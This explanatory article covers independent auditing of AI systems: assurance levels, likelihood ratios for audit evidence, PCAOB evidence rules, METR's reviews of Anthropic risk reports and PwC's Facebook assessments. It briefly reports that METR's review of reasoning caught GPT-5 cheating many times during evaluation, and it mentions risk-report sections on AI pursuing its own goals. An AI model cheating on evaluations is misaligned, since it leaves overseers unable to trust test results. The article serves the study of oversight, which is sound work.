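# Independent auditing of AI systems: what independence requires and when an audit counts as evidence

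## What an audit is and who takes part

An audit is an examination of an organisation's systems, records or conduct by someone who did not produce them. It is meant to let other people rely on a claim they cannot check themselves. Investors depend on audits of company accounts, and aircraft and drug makers are constantly audited. Since the late 2010s, researchers, companies and lawmakers have been trying to apply the practice to artificial intelligence.

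Suppose a company that sells access to an AI model announces that the model passed its safety tests before release. A hospital that might use the model to answer patients' questions and a regulator checking the announcement can both try the product, but neither can see how the company ran the tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information about such tests rarely gives the exact conditions, and rarely lets a reader judge whether the results hold under other conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The product the hospital buys may also differ from the one that passed, because a company can change how a product behaves without changing the model, for instance by loosening a content filter or connecting the model to a new tool.

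More openness would help, up to a point. Some of the missing detail is confidential for good reason, since a full description of a safeguard also helps people who want to break it, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. An audit addresses both problems by having someone with the right skills examine what the hospital cannot see and report a conclusion it can use.

### The parties and the parts

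The company in this example is the auditee, the organisation whose system or conduct the auditor examines. The hospital and the regulator rely on the report. Accountants have more formal names for these roles, set out in an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), which covers the checking of claims other than past financial results. In that standard, the auditee is the "responsible party", the auditor is the "practitioner", and the readers are the "intended users". The practitioner's conclusion must be designed to raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party, so a report that only reassures managers about their own statement does not fit the description.

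Someone also has to request the audit. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls this party the "audit client". The client can be a regulator or a customer, or, in an internal audit, the auditee itself.

An audit has four ingredients, whoever orders it. The first is an assertion, a statement by the auditee such as "the deployed model passed our safety tests". The second is a set of criteria, the standard that decides what counts as passing. ISO accepts many kinds, including laws, contracts, industry standards and the organisation's own policies. The choice of criteria can decide the result. If a company's policy requires its model to refuse 90% of requests for dangerous information, and the model does, an auditor who uses that policy as the criterion can truthfully report that the model meets it,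 even if a hospital would find 90% alarming.

The auditor next gathers audit evidence and compares it with the criteria. ISO defines this evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. A thousand pages of test summaries written by the company, for example, are a large quantity of rather weak evidence. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion, which is a conclusion on whether the assertion holds. The auditor is looking for misstatements, which in the IAASB's usage can be deliberate or accidental and can consist of omissions. A company that reports nine passed tests and leaves out a failed tenth may have misstated its results even though every sentence it published is true.

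The auditor can examine the assertion in two ways. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone else, usually the auditee, has done the measuring, and the auditor checks the result, for example by going through the AI company's test logs. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, for example by running the tests.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) takes its definition of a software audit from IEEE 1028, a standard of the engineers' association IEEE. The standard defines an audit as an independent check of whether software, and the process behind it, meets the rules that apply, which can range from government regulations to a project's own plans. The standard's word for meeting these rules is "conformance". It means that the auditor compares the software with a stated requirement, so a general impression that a system seems safe does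 not qualify. The definition does not settle how much distance between auditor and auditee is enough to make an audit "independent". The standard lists audits as one of five types of software review, alongside management reviews, technical reviews, inspections and walk-throughs, and explicitly excludes how to decide whether an audit is necessary and what to do with its results (IEEE, 2008). IEEE made the standard inactive in November 2019, but the definition is still usable.

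People use the word "audit" loosely in AI. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits of how AI systems work together with other components and their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or sketched an approach instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where certification requires an independent outside auditor, a systematic process that others can trace, and tests at the level where a fault would occur, which means testing the whole system for system-level faults. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks at least one of these.

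### What is not an audit

Several other activities produce documents that look like audit reports, and companies sometimes cite them as such. The most common is the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and they reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An evaluator might find that a model refused 97 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. This measurement doesn't establish whether 97 is good enough, or whether the company told the truth about its own tests. An audit often includes evaluations, but the auditor must also tie them to an assertion and to criteria.

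Red-teaming is a search for failures by people who behave like attackers. It resembles penetration testing, an older practice in computer security. Brundage and colleagues describe penetration testers as looking creatively for unexpected weaknesses and chaining small ones together, whereas an inspector with a checklist only confirms that the listed requirements are in place. Red-teaming can produce the best evidence an auditor gets, but the result depends heavily on the testers' skill. If a red team reports no serious failures, the hospital learns little unless it also knows how good the team was, how long it had and what it could access.

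A certificate is the document that a certification body issues after an audit against a standard, so it is only as reliable as that audit. Readers also tend to assume that it covers more than it does. Many certificates concern a management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. An AI company could hold such a certificate for well-run risk procedures while one of its models fails in ways the certification team did not test for.

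The IAASB excludes consulting from its definition of assurance. A consultant may be blunter with the company than any auditor would be, but the advice is for the company, and the hospital may never learn that the consultant recommended a delay. The IAASB also excludes "agreed-upon procedures", in which a firm carries out a list of checks settled in advance and reports what it found without giving an overall conclusion.

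### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify audits by the relationship between the auditor and the organisation being audited. ISO defines a first-party audit, or internal audit, as one that an organisation conducts on itself or has someone else conduct on its behalf. An audit by a hired outside firm can therefore still be a first-party audit. First-party audits of AI systems are usually done by a team of employees who did not build the system.

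A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. The hospital would be doing one if it sent its own specialists to inspect the AI company before signing a contract. Third-party audits are done by independent auditing organisations, such as certification bodies, or by government agencies and regulators.

These labels describe the auditor's position but not what the auditor was able to see. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's own statements may draw on deep inside knowledge but lack the credibility of statements from people with no conflict of interest, while outside assessors without such a conflict often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

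### Limited and reasonable assurance

Even a thorough auditor can be wrong. The IAASB defines engagement risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to matter to the people who use it. Auditors offer two levels of confidence, depending on how far they have reduced this risk.

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company's statement about its safety tests is correct in all material respects". In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, stating that, based on the procedures performed, nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

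The two sentences sound much alike to a quick reader, but they support very different degrees of reliance. An auditor can honestly write the negative one after a fairly light search. The IAASB requires limited assurance to be meaningful, which it takes to mean likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". That is not a high standard, and auditors use their professional judgement to decide how much work is needed to meet it.

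Neither grade is a guarantee. The public thinks an audit promises more than auditors take on, such as the absence of fraud. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap", and financial auditors have long struggled with it. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels for the most advanced AI companies. Auditors at the lower two levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, which only the upper two aim to address.

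### How the auditing of algorithms began

Researchers and journalists outside the companies carried out the early and best-known audits of algorithms. They took a product already on sale, fed it inputs they chose, and studied the outputs. They needed no contract with the maker and no more access than a customer had.

The standard example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a photographed face as male or female. They used 1,270 images of government officials from three Nordic and three African countries (*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, 2021). All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Error rates for that group went above 30% (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026), compared with between 0% and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men (*Oxford Handbook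 on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender*, 2019).

The study was persuasive in large part because Buolamwini and Gebru broke down the results by gender and skin type together. A single accuracy figure for each product would have hidden the differences between groups, and separate figures for gender or skin type alone would have understated them. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the early literature on algorithm audits, highlights that the differences were larger when the two were combined.

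The companies updated their products after publication and substantially narrowed the gaps. Two years later, *Saving Face* (2020) compared Microsoft and Amazon, whose products earlier audits had covered, with Clarifai, whose product no one had publicly audited for gender classification. It found noticeably larger disparities at Clarifai on that task. The comparison covers only three companies, and Clarifai may have differed for other reasons. Microsoft and Amazon also had their best scores on gender classification, the task the earlier audits had measured, so it is unclear how far the improvement extended to other tasks.

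Testing a product from outside can establish that it fails a group of people, but is less suited to explaining why. A second research team used similar photographs and also found the lowest accuracy for darker-skinned women, but concluded from further experiments that skin type by itself had very little effect. To find the cause, an auditor would usually want the training data and the model, both of which companies often guard as trade secrets.

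This was one of two reasons that Raji, Smart and colleagues gave in 2020 for adding internal audits to external ones. The other was that outsiders generally test a product after release, when it may already have harmed people, whereas employees can examine the data, design decisions and intermediate versions beforehand, and can advise the company to abandon the project. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Gebru, the co-author of *Gender Shades*. They set out a procedure for internal audits, known as SMACTR, and presented it as a complement to outside scrutiny, partly because an internal audit leaves documents that an outside auditor can use later. The access problem they described has eased only a little. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models still had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025.

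Raji and colleagues also conceded that outside experts are less exposed to an organisation's internal considerations, and that internal auditors report mainly to an internal audience. An audit's value depends on two probabilities. The detection chance is the probability that the auditor finds a serious problem if there is one, and the reporting chance is the probability that the auditor reports the problem once it is found. Outside researchers who test a public product can usually publish whatever they discover, but they will miss a failure that does not show in the outputs. An employee with full access may find such a failure within a week but then have to report it to the manager who has promised a launch date. If the hospital receives a favourable report on the AI company's safety tests, it needs to know whether the auditor could have found a failed test, and whether the report would then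 have included it.

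## How much an audit report can add to the company's own word

Suppose the hospital receives a favourable report. The auditor spent two weeks at the AI company, read its summary of the safety tests, interviewed the managers responsible and concluded that the model had passed. If the model had in fact failed, but the company had written the same summary and its managers had given the same answers, the auditor would have reached the same conclusion. The hospital already knew what the company claimed, so the report gives it no further reason to believe the claim, even if the auditor is honest and works hard.

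### Evidence as a ratio

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, also known as a Bayes factor: the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, a reader multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

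A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

*The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors should measure evidence this way. Auditing standards say audit evidence can support or contradict what managers assert. Derks and colleagues argue that the usual significance tests can only contradict it, because failing to find a problem doesn't show that there isn't one. In their example, an auditor tests the claim that at most 3% of a company's purchase orders carry an incorrect signature, and finds no errors in a sample of 99. Given the auditor's earlier view of the company's controls, that result is about 31 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. On the conventional scale they use, a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is "moderate", 10 to 30 is "strong", and 31 is just inside "very strong".

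The figure of 31 is valid only if the company played no part in choosing the orders. If the company had picked the 99 orders and checked them beforehand, the sample would be free of errors whether 1% or 20% of the other orders were wrong, and the ratio would be close to 1. The auditor's working papers might look the same in both cases.

The hospital's report has the same weakness. The truth about the model affects what the company asserts, and the assertion affects what the auditor reports:

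truth → assertion → report

If the report's only connection to the truth is through the company's claim, it is equally likely to be favourable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who had never heard the claim could still learn from the report what the company claims.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved a general version of this while asking whether a layperson should trust an expert more because other experts agree. If the second expert blindly follows the first, they will agree whether the first is right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with an expert only 80% of the time, or 40%, if they are just as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An auditor who criticised one company in five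 at random would seem tougher than one who approved every company, but the approvals would be no better as evidence.

Goldman argues that a second person's agreement adds evidence when that person could have recognised an error the first one missed. The second person might check the claim independently, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or they might listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after those objections fail. An auditor can likewise test the model or critically examine the company's argument that the model is safe.

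### DeAngelo's definition and the ratio for a clean report

To quantify how much evidence a clean report provides, one that finds nothing seriously wrong, a reader has to know how often the auditor would have reported a problem if there had been one. In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote the definition and build on it.

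This joint probability is the detection chance d multiplied by the reporting chance r. An auditor that finds 90% of serious problems but reports only 10% of those it finds has a joint probability of 9%. The product can't be higher than the smaller of the two numbers, so technical skill can't compensate for a reluctance to publish bad news.

The words "market assessed" mean that DeAngelo defined quality by what outsiders believe about the auditor. Outsiders rarely see the work, so they go by reputation, which can mislead them. In an example from Simunic and Stein, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a set of accounts contains a material error. Based on the auditor's reputation, the reader expects tests that catch 99% of such errors, and so puts the remaining risk at 1% after a clean opinion. But this time the auditor ran a lighter test that catches only 90%, so the real risk is 9%.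 The reader cannot tell this from the opinion.

DeAngelo's definition covers only the cases where something is wrong. A reader also needs the chance of a false alarm, f, which is the probability that the auditor reports a serious problem when there is none. The ratio then takes two steps. If the company's assertion is true, the auditor gives a clean report unless there is a false alarm, so the probability of a clean report is 1 − f. If the assertion is false, the auditor gives a clean report unless they find the problem and report it, so the probability is 1 − d·r. Dividing one by the other gives:

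likelihood ratio of a clean report = (1 − f) / (1 − d·r)

The ratio is 1 for an auditor who tests nothing and approves everything, because d and f are both 0. It is also 1 for an auditor who finds every problem but reports none and raises no false alarms, and for one who criticises companies at random, because then f equals d·r.

All three quantities apply to companies that have already said their systems are safe. This makes a high d harder to achieve, because the company has presumably fixed or admitted the problems it found easily, and the auditor has to find those it missed or hid.

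Simunic and Stein simplify the formula by setting f to zero, reasoning that an auditor who sees signs of an error will keep checking until a false alarm clears up. That is plausible for a set of accounts but less obviously right for AI safety, where the auditor and the company may disagree about whether a result counts as a failure even after more testing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the hospital believes that 800 of 1,000 AI companies have safe models. All 800 say their models are safe, and so do 120 (60%) of the 200 companies with unsafe models. Because the other 80 don't, a company's claim is some evidence of safety. Of the 920 companies that make the claim, 800 are right, so the claim alone raises the hospital's confidence in any one of them from 80% to 87.0%.

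Each of the 920 is then audited. The table compares an auditor who only confirms the assertion, one who runs a real test and reports every problem found, and one who runs the same test but reports only half the problems.

| Audit | d | r | f | Likelihood ratio | Safe companies with a clean report | Unsafe companies with a clean report | Chance that a company with a clean report is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
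| Confirmation only | 0 | any | 0 | 1.00 | 800 | 120 | 87.0% |
| Real test, all problems reported | 0.7 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.17 | 760 | 36 | 95.5% |
| Real test, half of problems reported | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.46 | 760 | 78 | 90.7% |

An audit that only confirms the company's word leaves the hospital 87.0% confident that the company is safe. A real test cuts the number of unsafe companies with a clean report from 120 to 36. If the auditor reports only half of what the test finds, that number rises to 78, and the hospital loses more than half of the confidence it would have gained. An auditor who depends on the company for future work has an obvious reason to report less, and the hospital can't tell from a clean report whether the auditor has done so.

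Even the better audit's ratio of 3.17 barely counts as "moderate" evidence on the scale that Derks and colleagues use. The hospital ends up 95.5% confident mainly because it was fairly confident to begin with. A hospital that started at 50% would reach 62.5% after the assertion and 84.1% after the clean report. To provide "strong" evidence, with a ratio of 10, an auditor with the same rate of false alarms would have to find and report about 90% of serious problems.

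Adverse reports from the real test are also informative, whereas the confirming auditor never produces any. The real test produces an adverse report on 84 of the 120 unsafe companies and, by mistake, on 40 of the 800 safe ones, so a company with an adverse report has only a 32% chance of being safe.

A hospital could easily misread the confirming report as a second opinion, independent of the company's and equally reliable. The hospital would then count the same information twice and arrive at 91.7%, which is higher than the 90.7% that a clean report justifies when the auditor runs a real test but suppresses half of the findings. So a company can gain more from a worthless report than from a moderately useful one if readers don't ask how the auditor reached its conclusion.

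In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply a similar calculation to audits of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. They start with faults that the audited system has already missed. For each kind of fault, they multiply the chance that the auditor catches it by the chance that the auditor reports it, and set the result to zero if someone could have altered the records to hide it. An agent that attests to its own work reveals none of these faults. An internal team that uses ordinary logs and a second agent from the same model family reveals an average of 3.0%, partly because the two agents tend to miss the same faults. An outside firm with different technology and tamper-evident records reveals an average of 83.7%.

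These percentages illustrate how little an audit can add even when a real team does a lot of work, but they aren't forecasts, because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose their inputs instead of measuring them. If d·r were 3.0% and there were no false alarms, a clean report would have a ratio of 1.03 and would raise the hospital's confidence from 87.0% to 87.3%. If d·r were 83.7%, the ratio would be 6.1 and the hospital's confidence would rise to 97.6%.

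### The case for confirmation

Most real auditors do more than copy out what a company tells them. Even an auditor who runs no tests usually asks managers to sign formal statements, reads the company's documents with some care, and tells the company in advance that a review is coming. These steps can all help, and adjusting the example can show how much.

**Signed statements.** A manager who lets an optimistic press release go out may hesitate to sign a representation to an auditor, because the signature makes it easier to hold that manager responsible later. In the example, this would lower the share of unsafe companies that assert safety, which is 60%. If it fell to 40%, the assertion alone would raise the hospital's confidence in safety to 90.9%, slightly higher than the real test does with half of its findings suppressed. This is a serious point in favour of representations, but the improvement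 comes from the assertion, and the auditor's report still has a ratio of 1. The hospital would gain just as much if the company sent it the signed statement directly, with the same legal consequences.

Liability is also a limited deterrent. Simunic and Stein expect people who lose money through a false statement to seek compensation from whoever made the error or failed to catch it, but doubt that the compensation will be complete. Auditors can defend themselves by showing they took due care. A manager who sincerely believes a false statement has no reason to fear signing it.

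Representations are more useful when they support a test that the auditor has also run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Those results came from METR's own work, which included an automated review of the model's reasoning that caught the model cheating many times. Truthful answers like these can justify a higher estimate of d in the formula. If an answer were false, d could be lower than METR and its readers thought, much as in Simunic and Stein's example of the lighter test.

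A critical reader can raise d above zero by reading carefully, without running any tests. In spring 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR questioned the report's survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Goldman had this kind of objection in mind, and the one about surveys drew on knowledge from outside the report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published one review of the existing text and another that accounted for the expected changes.

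An auditor can learn more by reading documents that the public can't see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though so far by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR had the private version and extensive other non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone with both versions could have noticed the difference in wording, but only because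 Anthropic had been more candid in private.

METR's reviewers had much less to work with when they reviewed a different section of the August report, on the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. They disclosed all of this, so readers can judge the review for themselves. The review's d can be no higher than a close reading of Anthropic's own account allows. The veto affects r, because Anthropic could have kept a sufficiently unwelcome review from the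 public.

Reading a company's documents also catches some false claims much more easily than others. Suppose half of the 120 unsafe companies that assert safety have left contradictions in their documents, while the other half have a consistent story. A reader who catches 40% of the careless half will find 24 companies, and if there are no false alarms, a clean report will raise the hospital's confidence that a company is safe to 89.3%. The reading therefore does some good overall, but it mainly misses the companies that are hardest to catch. Of the 96 unsafe companies that still get a clean report, 60 have a consistent story, so their share has risen from 50% to 62.5%.

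Companies may behave differently if they know an audit is coming. Simunic and Stein argue that managers who expect a credible audit have less opportunity to conceal conduct that harms the people relying on the accounts. In the example, some of the 200 unsafe companies might fix their models, which would raise the starting figure of 80%, and others might drop or soften claims they couldn't defend. If 50 of them fixed their models and the rest behaved as before, a company's assertion alone would make it 90.4% likely that its model was safe.

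Some evidence for this comes from financial auditing. *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* (Black, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) examined periods of misreporting connected with US enforcement actions between 1982 and 2012. Misconduct was more likely to end just after a company issued audited accounts or announced a change of auditor, particularly if the audit report contained explanatory language. The timing doesn't prove that the auditors were responsible, and the sample includes only cases that the regulator pursued. More importantly, financial auditors are expected to do more than repeat what managers tell them, and a company that knows its auditor will only ask for a signature has much less reason to change its behaviour.

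### The confident false claim

None of these effects helps much when a company makes a false claim with complete confidence, sometimes because it believes the claim. Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and had not noticed it earlier.

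If an auditor had asked during those eleven months whether the filters covered all conversations, a manager might well have signed a statement that they did. The threat of liability would not have stopped a manager who believed the statement was true. The company's documents might have been consistent with it. Expecting a review would not have helped either, because people can't fix a fault they don't know about. An auditor with a contractor's account could have tested the filter by sending a few prohibited requests.

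A company that lies carefully looks much the same to the auditor. It has signed the statement, its documents agree with one another, and it expects the review to go well. In the example, every unsafe company then asserts safety, so the assertion has a ratio of 1 and the hospital's confidence stays at its original 80%. A report that confirms the assertion leaves it there. Passing the real test raises it to 92.7%, provided the test still finds 70% of the problems and the auditor reports them all, because the test does not depend on the company's word.

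At AAL-1, the lowest assurance level Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors take the company's representations "largely at face value", though they may notice glaring gaps between its policies and its documentation. Brundage and colleagues still consider this meaningfully better than self-assessment alone, and the formula supports that view because AAL-1 auditors also run some tests of their own. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and can catch a company that published only its favourable results, although they may still miss sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

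## What audit rules allow an auditor to take on trust

Financial auditors have to take managers' word for some things. A large company makes more transactions than anyone could check, and only its managers know what they plan to do next year. Auditing rules therefore address how much of an auditor's opinion may depend on what the company says. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes these rules for audits of public companies. They don't bind auditors of AI systems, who also have to decide how far to rely on what a company tells them.

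### How auditors compare kinds of evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* contains the rules on evidence and describes the procedures an auditor can use. The table lists six of these procedures, with examples for an auditor checking the assertion "the deployed model passed our safety tests".

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Example in an AI audit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Asks the head of safety whether the model passed | A lie or an honest mistake |
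| Inspection | Examines records, documents or physical assets | Reads the test logs and the approval for release | Anything the company left out of its records |
| Observation | Watches staff carry out a procedure | Watches engineers run the safety tests | What the engineers do on other days |
| Confirmation | Obtains a written reply directly from another party | Asks an outside red team to send its findings straight to the auditor | Anything the red team didn't find |
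| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Works out the refusal rate again from the graded answers | Answers that the company graded wrongly |
| Re-performance | Carries out a procedure or control that staff carried out before | Runs the safety tests again on the deployed model | Flaws in the design of the tests |

The PCAOB gives general rules for comparing evidence rather than a single ranking. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. Original documents are more reliable than copies. Information from the company is more reliable if the company has effective controls over how it produces that information.

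Under these rules, asking the company's own staff is usually the weakest procedure, and re-performance is one of the strongest because the auditor produces the result. Inspection can be weak or strong, depending on the record. A log that a computer wrote automatically and no employee could edit is much better evidence than a slide a manager prepared for the auditor's visit.

Suppose the AI company reports that its model refused 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but the engineers tested an older version than the one on sale. The head of safety doesn't know this and confirms the figure. The summary in the company's files also gives 970, and the auditor gets the same total by adding up the graded answers. These three pieces of evidence agree, but they all come from the same faulty test. A careful reader of the logs might notice the wrong version number. Otherwise the auditor will discover the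 problem only by sending the 1,000 requests to the product on sale, which might refuse 910 of them. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

Re-performance has limits too. If all 1,000 requests are in English and the model is easier to fool in French, an auditor who repeats the test will get the same overly favorable result. The PCAOB treats this as a question of relevance, which depends partly on whether a procedure tests the assertion directly and on when the auditor performs it. Even a reliable test from March provides little evidence about a model that the company changed in June.

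AS 1105 states that asking company personnel does not, by itself, give an auditor enough evidence to conclude whether a control works. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, and a fair equivalent in AI is a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. So an auditor following this rule could not have concluded that Anthropic's filters covered every conversation just because its managers sincerely believed they did.

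The auditor also has to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. Completeness is often harder to establish, because every result in a folder of safety tests may be genuine even if the run that failed is missing. The PCAOB has a similar rule for electronic information that the company received from someone else and then gave to the auditor. The auditor should find out how the company obtained and handled the information, and check whether it was changed. Someone auditing an AI system who gets a red team's report from the company, instead of from the red team, would have to do the same.

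AS 1105 also covers analytical procedures, in which the auditor looks for inconsistent figures. If an AI company says it trained three models last year but paid for enough computing time to train five, the auditor has a reason to ask about the difference.

Auditors don't always follow the rules. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US securities regulator (SEC), lists examples of poor work found by PCAOB inspectors, including cases where auditors responded to a risk of fraud only by making inquiries. Inquiry is particularly weak against fraud because the people answering may be the ones committing it.

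### What a signed statement is for

Managers also make formal representations to the auditor, under AS 2805 in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. Near the end of an audit, senior managers, normally including the chief executive and chief financial officer, sign a letter confirming what they have told the auditor. For example, they state that they have handed over all financial records and know of no fraud by management.

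Under AS 2805, management's representations are evidence, but they are "not a substitute" for the procedures an auditor needs for a reasonable basis for an opinion. The auditor collects them in addition to performing those procedures. For instance, even if the procedures find nothing wrong with a company's dealings with its owners' relatives, the auditor should still ask managers to sign a statement that they know of no undisclosed dealings.

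The PCAOB accepts that an auditor must sometimes rely more heavily on a representation. If a company intends to close part of its business, the auditor may find little evidence of that intention beyond what managers say. An AI company's statement that it has no plans to loosen a safety filter would be similar. The auditor can look for emails or draft plans that contradict the statement, but can't test the intention itself. The auditor can, however, test a claim that the filter is working today.

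Three further rules in AS 2805 would be useful to AI auditors:

- If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor should investigate, and should also reconsider whether to rely on the managers' other representations. An AI company that wrongly says it tested the deployed version has therefore damaged more than one claim.
- If managers refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion, and would ordinarily give no opinion at all or withdraw.
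- If something prevents the auditor from carrying out a necessary procedure on an important matter, a signature doesn't fix the problem. The auditor must qualify the opinion, meaning state an exception to it, or decline to give one.

The last rule is probably the most important for AI. Suppose a company signs a statement that its training data contains no patient records but won't let the auditor search the data. Under AS 2805, the auditor could not issue a clean report based on the signed statement alone, and would have to tell readers that it couldn't search the data.

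Under AS 1000, the PCAOB's general standard, auditors should not assume that management is honest or dishonest, and should not be satisfied with evidence that is "less than persuasive". An auditor can therefore insist on a test without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

Facebook's privacy assessments show what can happen when an auditor does a lot of work but relies heavily on the company's own account. In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement, which became a final order in July 2012, required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily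 Herald.

In April 2013, Facebook sent the FTC the first assessment, with a letter calling it the result of an "exhaustive examination" (Facebook, 2013). Thirteen people from PwC had spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings with staff. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

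PwC said it tested Facebook's controls by inquiry (asking staff about them), observation (watching procedures) and inspection (examining documents and other material). It did not mention re-performance. PwC worked under the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, not the PCAOB's, and the institute's standards evidently allowed a clean opinion on that basis. Facebook had the details of the tests removed from the public version as trade secrets, so outsiders could not judge how thorough the tests were.

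Facebook's managers also wrote the criteria. They turned the order's general requirements into nine assertions about Facebook's own programme, drawing on privacy principles from the accounting profession. PwC then gave its opinion on the programme as management had described it, and stated that it had not evaluated whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

One of the nine assertions concerned outside developers, who build apps that run on Facebook. Facebook asserted that it disclosed personal information to them only for purposes it had announced, and with the user's "implicit or explicit consent". The word "implicit" made the assertion easier to satisfy, because if a user's settings let a friend's app collect their information, Facebook could argue that the user had consented by leaving the settings alone.

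The assertion also covered only the moment when Facebook handed over the information. To catch developers who misused it afterwards, Facebook listed monitoring controls such as user complaints and a check for apps without a working link to a privacy policy. Neither is likely to catch a developer who posts a privacy policy and secretly sells the data, because users wouldn't know to complain.

In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users from the maker of a personality quiz app. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's 2017 assessment, puts the number at 87 million.

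PwC's 2017 assessment covered the two years to 11 February 2017 and was favourable. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC's opinion, which repeated the 2013 opinion almost word for word, including the statement that it was based on the programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". According to MediaPost, Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015, more than a year before PwC finished the report. 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook's privacy protections a pass* dates the report to 12 April 2017, while The Star (2018) gives December 2017.

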